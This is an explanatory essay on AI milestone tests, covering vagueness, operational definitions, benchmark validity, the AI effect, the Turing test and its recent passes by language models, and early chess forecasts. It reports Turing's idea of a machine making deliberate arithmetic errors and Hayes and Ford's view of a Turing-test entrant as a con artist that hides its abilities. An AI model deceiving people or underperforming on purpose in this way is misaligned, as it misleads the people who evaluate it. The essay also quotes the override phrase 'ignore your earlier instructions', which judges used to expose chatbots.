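# Why tests for AI milestones miss what people cared about, and the dispute over moving the goalposts

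## How a vague idea becomes a test

An AI milestone is an event or level of ability that people choose in advance to mark progress in artificial intelligence. Examples include beating the world chess champion and conversing well enough to pass for a human. At least one commercial contract has also contained a milestone. People hope for or fear things from AI, such as a machine that can reason about anything or one that can take over an employee's work, but there is no set way to decide when these have arrived. A milestone replaces that hope or fear, the original concern, with something a referee can check.

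Machines have passed many of these tests, but the results have often disappointed people because the winning system lacked something they had assumed would come with passing. Doubters then say the test never captured what mattered, and their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts, meaning that they changed the standard to avoid conceding that a machine had met it. Who is right in a given case depends a good deal on how somebody first turned a vague idea into a test. Philosophers, physicists and psychologists have studied that step closely, mostly without computers in mind.

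### Tall people and intelligent machines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry gives the usual definition, that a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Tall" is the stock example. A man of 200 cm is tall and a man of 150 cm is not, but a man of 180 cm, the case in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring his height more precisely would not settle whether to call him tall, because that requires a decision about the word.

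Anyone who needs an answer has to decide where to draw the line. They might define "tall" as taller than 185 cm, though 186 cm would have served just as well. Replacing a vague idea with one of several possible exact versions is called precisification. An old Greek puzzle shows why the everyday meaning of a word can't determine which version to use. If ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, then removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain that is still a heap, which is absurd. Some philosophers reply that vague words do have exact boundaries but nobody can know where they are. Even if that is true, anyone who needs a line still has to choose one.

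Choosing an exact cutoff for "tall" does little harm because all the candidates lie on one scale. If one person chooses 185 cm and another chooses 186 cm, they disagree only about people whose height falls between the two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "intelligent" as an example of a word that is also vague about which qualities count and how to weigh them against each other. Exact definitions of "intelligent machine" therefore don't fall on a single scale, and a machine can satisfy one that sounds very demanding while failing one that sounds easy.

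Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks about as well as people. It has no agreed exact definition, and the proposed versions differ widely. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sorted these versions by the choices behind them. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 measuring the fraction of human jobs that programs can do acceptably. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested sending a machine into an average American home to make coffee, and Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar would give it $100,000 and see whether it can turn that into a million within months. A trading program might pass the money test but would fail the coffee test, and a good kitchen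 robot might do the reverse. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that these are choices about what is worth valuing, even when their proposers present them as technical. In their view, leaving physical tasks out of the definition ranks mental work above manual work.

The same system can be AGI under one definition and not under another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied several families of definition to the claim that current generative AI systems count as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based only on task performance. It failed under definitions that compare a system with the whole profile of human mental abilities, and under those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions gave no verdict without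 evidence that the systems replace workers. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so each verdict is open to dispute, and newer systems may do better under every definition. But the verdicts differ because of the definitions, not because of disagreement about what the systems could do. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or how much time and help.

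### Letting the measurement fix the meaning

One way to end such quarrels is to declare that the test is the definition. The classic statement of this view comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) entry, he created pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before, and at those pressures every existing gauge broke down. Before he could claim a record, he had to work out what a claim about pressure meant.

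In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". An operational definition in this spirit defines a term by the procedure that decides whether it applies. For example, to find the length of a house, we lay a measuring rod against the wall, mark where it ends, move it along and count. To measure a moving street car the same way, we would have to climb aboard with the rod. If the car goes too fast for that, we need another procedure, and for very fast bodies Einstein supplied one that uses light. Bridgman held that, strictly speaking, two procedures make two concepts, and each should have its own name. Readers have often seen Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace "Can machines think?" with a conversation game as a similar move.

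Defining a concept by the procedure that measures it ends disputes, but it also means nobody can ask whether the procedure measures the concept well, since it does so by definition. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already run into this problem in 1923, when he remarked that "intelligence is what the tests test". As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues read him, he worried that psychologists had set aside most of what people mean by intelligence and kept the part their tests could measure. Bridgman himself admitted in 1938 that his famous sentence went too far when taken out of context. The whole world can agree on a standard metre without it covering everything people mean by length, and later psychologists settled for treating operational definitions as provisional tools that pin down one part of a term's meaning.

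Bridgman did allow scientists to keep one name for two procedures if the results agree wherever both apply. Measuring a field with rods gives the same length as measuring it with light signals, so "length" can cover both. Tests of human intelligence partly meet this condition, because people who score well on one mental task tend to score well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern in a single factor called *g*, whose meaning they dispute. Someone who plays chess brilliantly can nearly always also follow a story and plan a journey. Nothing guarantees the same pattern in a machine that engineers have built or trained in some other way, though it was natural to expect it.

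### Carnap's bargain and Strawson's complaint

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave a more forgiving account of how exact concepts replace vague ones. He called the method explication and set it out most fully in 1950. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) describes it in two steps. The first step is to say informally, with examples, which use of the old word is meant. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, wanted an exact concept for "true" as in "true sentence", not as in "true friend". The second step is to state rules for the new concept.

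Carnap set four requirements for the replacement, each a matter of degree. It should be similar enough to the old concept that people can use it in most of the places where they used the old one. It should be more exact. It should be fruitful, which in science means that scientists can state many laws with it. And it should be simple, though simplicity only decides between candidates that already do well on the rest. His own example is the replacement of "warmer" by temperature, which *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) goes through in detail. Things that feel warmer mostly have a higher temperature, thermometers supply exact rules of use, and temperature appears in the law that governs gases, which is short.

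Similarity in this sense allows an exact concept to exclude things the vague one clearly covered. The everyday word "fish" once clearly covered whales, but biologists needed something like "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes them. Astronomers similarly redefined "planet" in 2006. They had found Eris, a body more massive than Pluto, and could not say whether it was the tenth planet, so they wrote a definition that excluded both. On Carnap's view, such a definition is not correct or incorrect in itself, only better or worse for a purpose. Several exact versions can coexist for different purposes, and a more exact version can later replace an earlier one. Explication can therefore change the classification of clear cases if the new concept is useful enough, whereas precisifying "tall" only settles the doubtful ones.

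A proposed test of machine intelligence is usually exact and simple from the start, since a game has a clear winner and a puzzle has one right answer. It may also be fruitful, if pursuing it produces new methods. Its similarity to the original idea is less certain. Carnap could check temperature against many familiar cases of warm and cold things, but the people who first proposed tests for thinking machines had no such machines to check their tests against, and had to rely on how the tests sorted people.

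Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, thought that replacing an ordinary concept with an exact one was a mistake for many purposes. In a 1963 essay he compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. To lay down rules for an exact scientific concept, when the puzzle was about an ordinary one, is "to change the subject". Pinder sets out the argument behind this comparison. Suppose a plate feels warm to one person and cold to another, and we wonder whether it can really be either. If we ask about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer gives one reading and at most one of the two people has guessed it. Yet we have learned nothing about warmth, or about why there seemed to be a puzzle. Everyday concepts serve many purposes and scientific ones serve few, so the original difficulty remains for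 the purposes that the new concept doesn't serve.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on his work, Carnap replied that many such puzzles come from loose wording, and that a puzzle that disappears once the wording is exact was never a real problem. He compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs, and an exact concept to a microtome, the instrument that cuts very thin slices for the microscope. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome of dodging the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher has pointed out that the comparison is weak because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher did want to know about the ordinary concept.

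Whether an exact test can replace a vague idea about AI depends on what someone wanted to find out. A research group that needs to compare this year's program with last year's can use the exact test and be content. But a person who wanted to know whether machines would ever think, or whether they would soon do everybody's job, was asking about the vague idea, and the test answers that question only as far as somebody can explain how the two are related. Strawson emphasized this point. He argued that when an exact concept does clarify an ordinary one, it does so through a plain-language account of where the two match and where they differ.

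### What a score stands for

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea developed around things like personality, which nobody can observe directly, so testers have to use a proxy that is easier to measure. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in Princeton, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, never to the test alone. A chess match shows who wins at chess, and a problem can arise only when somebody reads the result as evidence of something else.

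The most common proxy in AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because a benchmark measures an abstract quality indirectly, and that quality has no definite unit. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the quality of interest, the task and the scoring rule. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the quality is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of primary-school word problems, and a response scores if it exactly matches the right answer. Hardly anyone cares about the word problems themselves. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), people care whether a system can do mathematics because its ability to file their taxes or teach their children depends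 on it.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from papers at the leading conferences up to 2024. Of these papers, 78% defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so around six in ten papers had a disputed definition or none. Only 53% offered any evidence for construct validity, meaning that the test measures the intended quality, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. When two experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes from such figures that many benchmarks are largely useless. That is a stronger claim than the figures support, because a benchmark may measure what its makers hoped even if they never defended it. The review does show that for about half of these tests, readers couldn't tell from the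 paper whether the test measured what it was meant to.

### Four ways to miss

The most obvious way a test can fail is by leaving out part of what people cared about, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. A typed conversation, for example, involves no physical skill, so passing one can't settle the matter for someone whose idea of human-level ability includes making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, as in Wozniak's test. Bean and colleagues describe a much subtler gap in benchmarks that reuse questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence of how well a model will handle harder numbers.

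Sometimes a test covers the right material, but a candidate passes in a way nobody anticipated, without necessarily cheating. Messick gives the example of a sight-reading exam in which the performer already knows the piece. The performer plays very well, but the examiner learns nothing about their sight-reading. Clues in the layout of a question can have the same effect. With language models, the obvious danger is that the training text included the questions or close variants of them. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing old material makes this more likely, and more than a third of the benchmarks in their review reused earlier benchmarks or human exams.

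Other tests work well until people begin to aim at them. Suppose a school inspector judges spelling by a list of fifty words. As long as no one has seen the list, it is quite a good proxy, since children who can spell those fifty can generally spell others. Once teachers drill the fifty, scores go up but spelling doesn't improve. The test is the same, but the score stops tracking the ability once people have a reason to raise it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Benchmarks are especially exposed to it because researchers use them to decide which changes to a model count as improvements and what to work on next.

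Scores also vary with the conditions of testing. An exam written in difficult prose will mark down poor readers who know the subject. Language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a question, and about a fifth of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues require answers in a particular format, so a model can know the right answer but get the format wrong. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that determines what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. The other three failures mostly make a machine look more capable than it is, but a poor set-up can also hide an ability it has. Knowing the test conditions is therefore as important for interpreting a failed test as a passed one.

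### The AI effect

When people think less of a test after a machine passes it, the explanation may also lie with the people. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described the pattern in *Machines Who Think* (1979). Each time researchers got a computer to do something that had seemed to need intelligence, critics said it was not really thinking, and the solved problem no longer counted. She called it an odd paradox that the field's successes passed into other domains and left AI researchers with only the problems they had not yet solved. Douglas Hofstadter gives a shorter version in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," which he credits to the computer scientist Larry Tesler and calls Tesler's theorem.

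This pattern is now called the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI research, but most people who use them today think of them as ordinary software. People disagree about why this happens. The computer scientist Michael Kearns has suggested that people want to keep a special place for human beings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has observed that once people understand a system, it loses its mystery and looks like mere computation. Some philosophers see no bias at all, and hold that people can learn a new distinction from a successful machine, such as the one between playing chess and reasoning in general.

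The AI effect is a claim about how people in general have talked over many decades. Moving the goalposts is a charge against particular people over a particular test. The charge is that they changed the standard after a machine met it, and that they did so to avoid conceding. Dates will usually settle the first part. The second part, motive, is harder to establish, because someone whose test had really missed the original concern would also ask for a different test after the result.

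## The Turing test: a conversation game in place of "Can machines think?"

The best-known test of machine intelligence comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the British mathematician Alan Turing. He began the paper with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it within a paragraph to avoid defining "think". If the word means whatever people commonly use it to mean, he reasoned, then an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd. He asked instead whether a digital computer could do well in a game, a question close to the old one but much less ambiguous.

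The game has three players, and Turing first described it without a machine. An interrogator sits alone in a room and exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman elsewhere, knowing them only as X and Y. The interrogator has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help, though insisting that she is the real woman does her little good, because the man can type the same thing. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most later readers have simplified the game, so that a person and a machine each try to convince a judge that they are the human. This version is what people usually mean by the Turing test.

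In the original game, the pass mark depends on how well men play. A machine matches a man if interrogators catch it no more often than they catch him. Turing set no fixed percentage, but he did predict that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Computers would then fool interrogators at least 30% of the time. Some people later treated 30% as the pass mark, though Turing meant it as a forecast. He also predicted that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

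### What Turing wanted the game to cover

Turing liked typed messages because they separate a person's intellectual abilities from physical ones. He did not want to mark a machine down for losing a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast about their looks or strength, but the interrogator can't ask for a demonstration. Turing also liked that the questions could cover almost any other subject. In his sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a move in a chess endgame. The player declines to write the sonnet, takes half a minute to do the sum and gets it wrong by 100. Turing explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

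Turing also set feelings aside. Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of surgery, had argued in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of emotions it has felt, and know that it has written it. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could be sure that other people think either, and that in practice we rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but did not believe anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

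Turing wanted the game to detect understanding. He compared it to a viva voce, an oral exam that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it like a parrot, and he imagined examining a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. After the machine agrees that Mr Pickwick reminds it of Christmas, the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Each reply has to fit the one before it and draw on ordinary knowledge of poems, weather and people. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep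 this up an easy contrivance.

### Definition or evidence

Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which makes his game sound like an operational definition of "think", of the kind Bridgman recommended. Some early AI researchers read him that way. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024), John McCarthy and Claude Shannon wrote in 1956 of "the Turing definition of thinking".

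Other passages in the paper don't fit the reading of the game as a definition of thinking. Turing granted that a machine might think very differently from us and lose the game for that reason, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. He called this a very strong objection, but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine does succeed. So success counts in a machine's favour, but a machine that fails might still think, which would be impossible if the game defined thinking. Turing also admitted that opinions would differ about whether the new question was a fair substitute for the old one, and a definition would leave no room for that doubt. And a viva voce, to which he compared the game, is evidence of understanding that a student had or lacked before the examination.

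Turing's own purpose may have been less serious than either reading suggests. Jack Copeland's introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* quotes Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing, who remembered the paper as propaganda meant to get philosophers and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers could do more than calculate. Turing read passages aloud to Gandy with a smile and sometimes a giggle. In 2013 Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, called the test "a joke, sort of".

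If the game provides evidence, its value depends on whether a machine could win without understanding. Turing discussed this only briefly. He allowed that the machine's best strategy might not be to answer as a person naturally would, but he thought this was unlikely to make much difference and said he would assume that it didn't. Much of the test's later history bears on that assumption.

### The Loebner Prize and the case for dropping the test

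The first regular Turing test contest began in 1991 with money from Hugh Loebner, an American businessman. According to an account on the site Gigamonkeys, the organisers advertised in Boston newspapers for people who could speak English and type, and set up ten terminals, each connected to either a program or a person. They ran only a limited version of the test because no program had any chance in an unrestricted conversation. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who served as a referee, wrote in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the first prize was $1,500, and that Loebner had reportedly reserved $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test. Loebner also insisted that the committee award a prize every year, so somebody won even when every program was hopeless, and small tricks could decide the winner.

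One winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at the speed of a human typist. The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford took this as a sign of what the game rewards, and in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) they urged their field to abandon the test. They argued that anyone who tries to pass it ends up building "an artificial con artist", because thinking and talking like a person isn't enough to win. The machine must also work out what impression it is making, hide any ability that people lack and, since the judge must choose between the two players, make its human opponent look mechanical.

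Hayes and Ford also objected to the design as an experiment. A machine passes when judges fail to find a difference between it and a person, and psychology students learn early not to design a study around finding nothing, because a better search might have found something. In the original game, for example, a well-read judge might know of research suggesting that American women use more colour words than men, and watch for "crimson" where a man would type "red". A man who wanted to win would have to learn the same research, and then the judge would need a newer clue. So a pass can mean that the machine is intelligent or that the judge asked poor questions. To tell which, one must already know which questions reveal intelligence, a problem Turing had hoped to avoid. The details of his proposal had also blurred by this time. Hayes and Ford describe ten-minute conversations and a machine that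 succeeds 70% of the time, but Turing had written five minutes and, in effect, 30%.

Their best-known argument compares AI with flight. For centuries people tried to fly by copying birds, and progress came when engineers stopped copying and worked on lift and control as separate problems. Aeroplanes still can't land on a branch, but nobody considers that a failure. Hayes and Ford thought AI researchers should likewise be happy to build machines that do one useful thing well without resembling people. This is a good reason not to adopt the test as a research goal, but a weaker objection to using it as evidence that a machine thinks, because a machine that flew just like a bird would certainly be flying.

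The deadline in Turing's forecast passed around 2000 with no program anywhere near success. The philosopher Larry Hauser (2001), in *Look who's moving the goal posts now*, counted this failure in the test's favor. Some had feared that the test was too easy, but it had turned out to be hard, and he concluded that it was an apt test of human-level intelligence and that such intelligence was not coming soon. He also thought Turing's other prediction had come true, since people now spoke quite routinely of computers as thinking, and he took this to support the view that computers already had some degree of intelligence. But difficulty alone doesn't show what a test measures. Hauser's argument also needs the assumption that only a machine with human-level intelligence could pass, and in 2001 nobody could check that, because no machine had passed.

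### Kurzweil's bet and Eugene Goostman

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms in Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out their own version of the test, which they wrote because Turing had left so much open.

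Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The candidates may invent their life stories. The two men agreed in advance that they could amend the rules for a few stated reasons, including a conflict between the rules and Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence.

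On 8 June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called "Eugene Goostman" was the first to pass the Turing test. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute chats, just over the 30% in Turing's forecast. Integral Options (2014) reported that Kurzweil refused to count it as an early win in his bet. He posted a transcript of his own chat with the program to show how poor it was, and according to *How hard should the Turing test be* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed.

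SelfAwarePatterns' *What does the Turing test really mean* (2014) asked whether people who rejected the result were just moving the goalposts. It attributed the score to judges making allowances for a child writing in a foreign language, so that evasive or confused answers look normal and hide how little the program can do. The accusation fits Kurzweil especially poorly, because his standard had been public for twelve years and relaxing it would have won him the bet. The announcement, by contrast, treated Turing's guess about progress as a definition of success.

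The bet was still open in the spring of 2026. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, had asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether a computer would meet the bet's terms in time. In October 2025, forecasters there gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. In May 2026, Kurzweil still predicted 2029 and thought the date might be conservative, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación (2026).

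### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Large language models changed the situation within a few years. In three-player tests with older models, judges had picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, then ran preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They released the results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

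A judge saw a split screen with two chats, one with another participant and one with an AI system, and after five minutes had to say which was the human. The judges and human players were 126 psychology students at the university and, in a separate run, 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Together they played 1,023 games. The AI systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, both strong models at the time; OpenAI's older GPT-4o; and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, usually by turning the user's own words into a question. People have long credited ELIZA with more understanding than it has, so it was a useful check on whether judges could tell even a simple program from a person.

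GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played under two sets of instructions. The plain version told the model that it was in a Turing test and should try to seem human, and gave background such as recent news. The persona version also told the model to behave like a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. GPT-4o played only with the plain instructions.

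The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the AI system as the human, so guessing would produce 50%. The last column comes from a third study, with 205 paid participants and fifteen-minute chats. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead.

| System | Students, 5 min | Paid participants, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Paid participants, 15 min |
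|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa, plain | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real people it was up against by a wide margin in both groups. LLaMa's results among the students were not reliably different from chance. These results largely answer Hayes and Ford's complaint about experiments that find no difference, because the judges did find one between people and ELIZA, and another between people and GPT-4.5, in the machine's favour.

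Without the persona, both models did much worse. The students spotted them well over half the time, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt doesn't spoil the result, since every program needs instructions and ELIZA's rules also came from a person. Turing would probably have agreed, because he expected programmers to build in touches such as the arithmetic mistakes. But the persona mostly changed the model's manner. The same underlying model, GPT-4.5, scored 36% without the persona and 73% with it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that would take.

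The bottom of the table raises more doubt about what the score measures. GPT-4o could write essays and working code, and ELIZA can do neither, yet judges took the two for human about equally often. Some judges who chose ELIZA said it was sarcastic, or that an AI would not be so rude. Among the paid participants, ELIZA came within three points of reaching the 30% in Turing's forecast.

### What the judges looked for

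Turing had imagined an interrogator who asked about sonnets and chess. In these games, judges made small talk about the other player's day or job 61% of the time, and half the time they asked about opinions, feelings or humour. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges most often explained their verdicts by pointing to writing style, such as a typo or a natural-sounding phrase, and then to the flow of the conversation. They also took ignorance as a sign of being human, and verdicts based on it were among the most accurate.

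Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures how well a player fits the judge's idea of a person, or departs from the judge's idea of a machine. This explains how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than the humans. They don't accept that simple tricks account for the whole result, because the machine had to look more convincing than a real person in the same game, and it usually did. The gap between ELIZA and the persona models supports their view. Good conversation takes real ability, but that ability is different from the understanding Turing's examiner was probing for, which most of these judges never tested.

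Part of the reason is that the judges have changed. Hayes and Ford had noticed this at the Loebner contest, where some judges took a woman for a machine because she typed long, well-written paragraphs full of information. They pointed out that in Pascal's day, people were amazed that a machine could do arithmetic at all. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a similar point in a 2024 essay in *Science*, *The Turing test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence*. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, and dropped the idea when a computer did it. Mitchell thinks they may change their minds about fluent conversation in the same way. When Turing chose conversation as his test, only people could do it, so the ability to talk had always come with the rest of human intelligence.

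Since machines passed the Turing test, researchers have been quick to call for retiring it. In October 2025, computer scientists, psychologists and others met in London for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, and speakers called the test a poor measure of current AI, according to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* in *Communications of the ACM*. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that argues against judging AI by how well it imitates people. Hayes and Ford made nearly the same case in 1995, when every program was failing badly, which weakens the suspicion that critics rejected the test because machines had passed it. That suspicion would be more reasonable toward a critic who had trusted the test until 2025.

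### Longer tests and tougher judges

A defender of the test can reply that Jones and Bergen ran a weak version of it, in which the judges were ordinary people who made small talk over a few messages. A long examination by well-informed, hostile judges, which some forecasting questions already specify, might measure what Turing wanted the test to measure.

So far, extra time has not helped judges much. In the fifteen-minute study, they exchanged nearly three times as many messages and identified ELIZA more often, but they still did no better than chance against either persona model. LLaMa's score among paid participants fell from 65% at five minutes to 56% at fifteen, but a gap of that size could easily be luck. Kurzweil and Kapor's rules call for two hours, and nobody has published a test of that length with these models.

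Better judges might make more difference. People who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate, but none of the groups consisted of experts. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried to expose the model with commands such as "ignore your earlier instructions". Jones and Bergen can't say whether these methods worked or whether sharper judges happened to use them. Even if the methods do work, and an expert can use them to identify any current model in two minutes, that wouldn't show whether the model understands sonnets. A model that responds oddly to gibberish may still explain well why "a winter's day" won't do. As judges get better at spotting machines, failing the test becomes weaker evidence that a machine can't think, and Turing never gave failure much weight.

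Success in a longer test would mean more than success in a short one. In two hours a judge can return to an earlier answer, teach the other player something new and see whether it makes use of it, or check a life story for contradictions. Goostman would very likely have failed such a test. But the judges would have to use the time that way, and someone trying to spot a machine has good reason to look for slips in the imitation instead. The machine's makers likewise have reason to improve the imitation. *The flawed Turing test*, a forum essay, points out that a convincing conversation would be far more impressive from a program built for another purpose. Language models are a mixed case, because their makers did not design them for this game but did train them to continue text written by people, which is very close to imitating people.

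Turing's comparison of the game to a viva voce, or oral exam, suggests another way to fix it. An examiner could question a machine openly, with no rival player and for as long as necessary, about why it gave the answers it did. This would follow his concern with understanding more closely than a longer imitation game would, and a machine would gain nothing by posing as a person. The exam would still leave out physical skills and feelings, which Turing chose to exclude. It would also lose the simple verdict that made the game attractive, because examiners would have to agree on which answers show understanding, and they could easily disagree about that as much as people in 1950 disagreed about "think".

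## Chess: a game taken to require general reasoning

Unlike an oral exam, a chess game has a clear result. Players agree on which moves are legal and what counts as winning, and by the 1950s they also had numerical ratings, so anyone could follow a program's progress. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, describes how people had long seen chess as the height of human intellect and taken skill at it as a strong sign of general intelligence. These features made chess a ready proxy for whether machines could reason.

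In 1946, Turing gave a chess-playing computer as an example of a thinking machine, and he later wrote a chess program on paper because no computer could yet run it. In the 1950 paper that introduced the conversation game, he mentioned two areas where machines might begin to compete with people, chess and learning to understand and speak English.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, conceded in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that the problem was "perhaps of no practical importance", but he hoped that solving it would help with others, such as translating languages, routing telephone calls and logical deduction. Chess suited a computer because its moves are discrete and its goal is definite, and it bore on machine thought because people generally believed that skilful play required thinking. Shannon wrote that if a computer played well, people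 would have to accept that machines can think or "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'", but he did not recommend either course.

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had already written a program that proved theorems, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". According to Ensmenger, they added the condition that the program had to find good moves for the right reasons, by simulating human thought.

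### Forecasts from 1957 and 1979

On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan factories and supply lines. In the talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), he made a forecast that people still quote. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. He also predicted that within the same period most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

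In the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell separate problems that people can state in numbers and solve by a known method from the looser ones that fill an executive's day, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. People solve the looser ones with judgement and rules of thumb, and Simon and Newell believed that computers had begun to do the same. They expected machines to handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future", with chess as one early item in that much larger programme.

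Douglas Hofstadter made a different forecast in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but they would be "programs of general intelligence" and as moody as people. If asked to play, such a program might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, that this seemed far-fetched to him even at the time.

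Both forecasts tied championship chess to general reasoning. Simon and Newell thought machines were acquiring general reasoning fast and expected a machine champion soon, while Hofstadter thought no machine would become champion until it could reason generally.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Shannon's paper already contained the core of the method. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to roughly a thousand positions, and there are about 10^120 possible 40-move games. A computer checking a million games per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A program therefore has to stop searching after a few moves and estimate which side is ahead.

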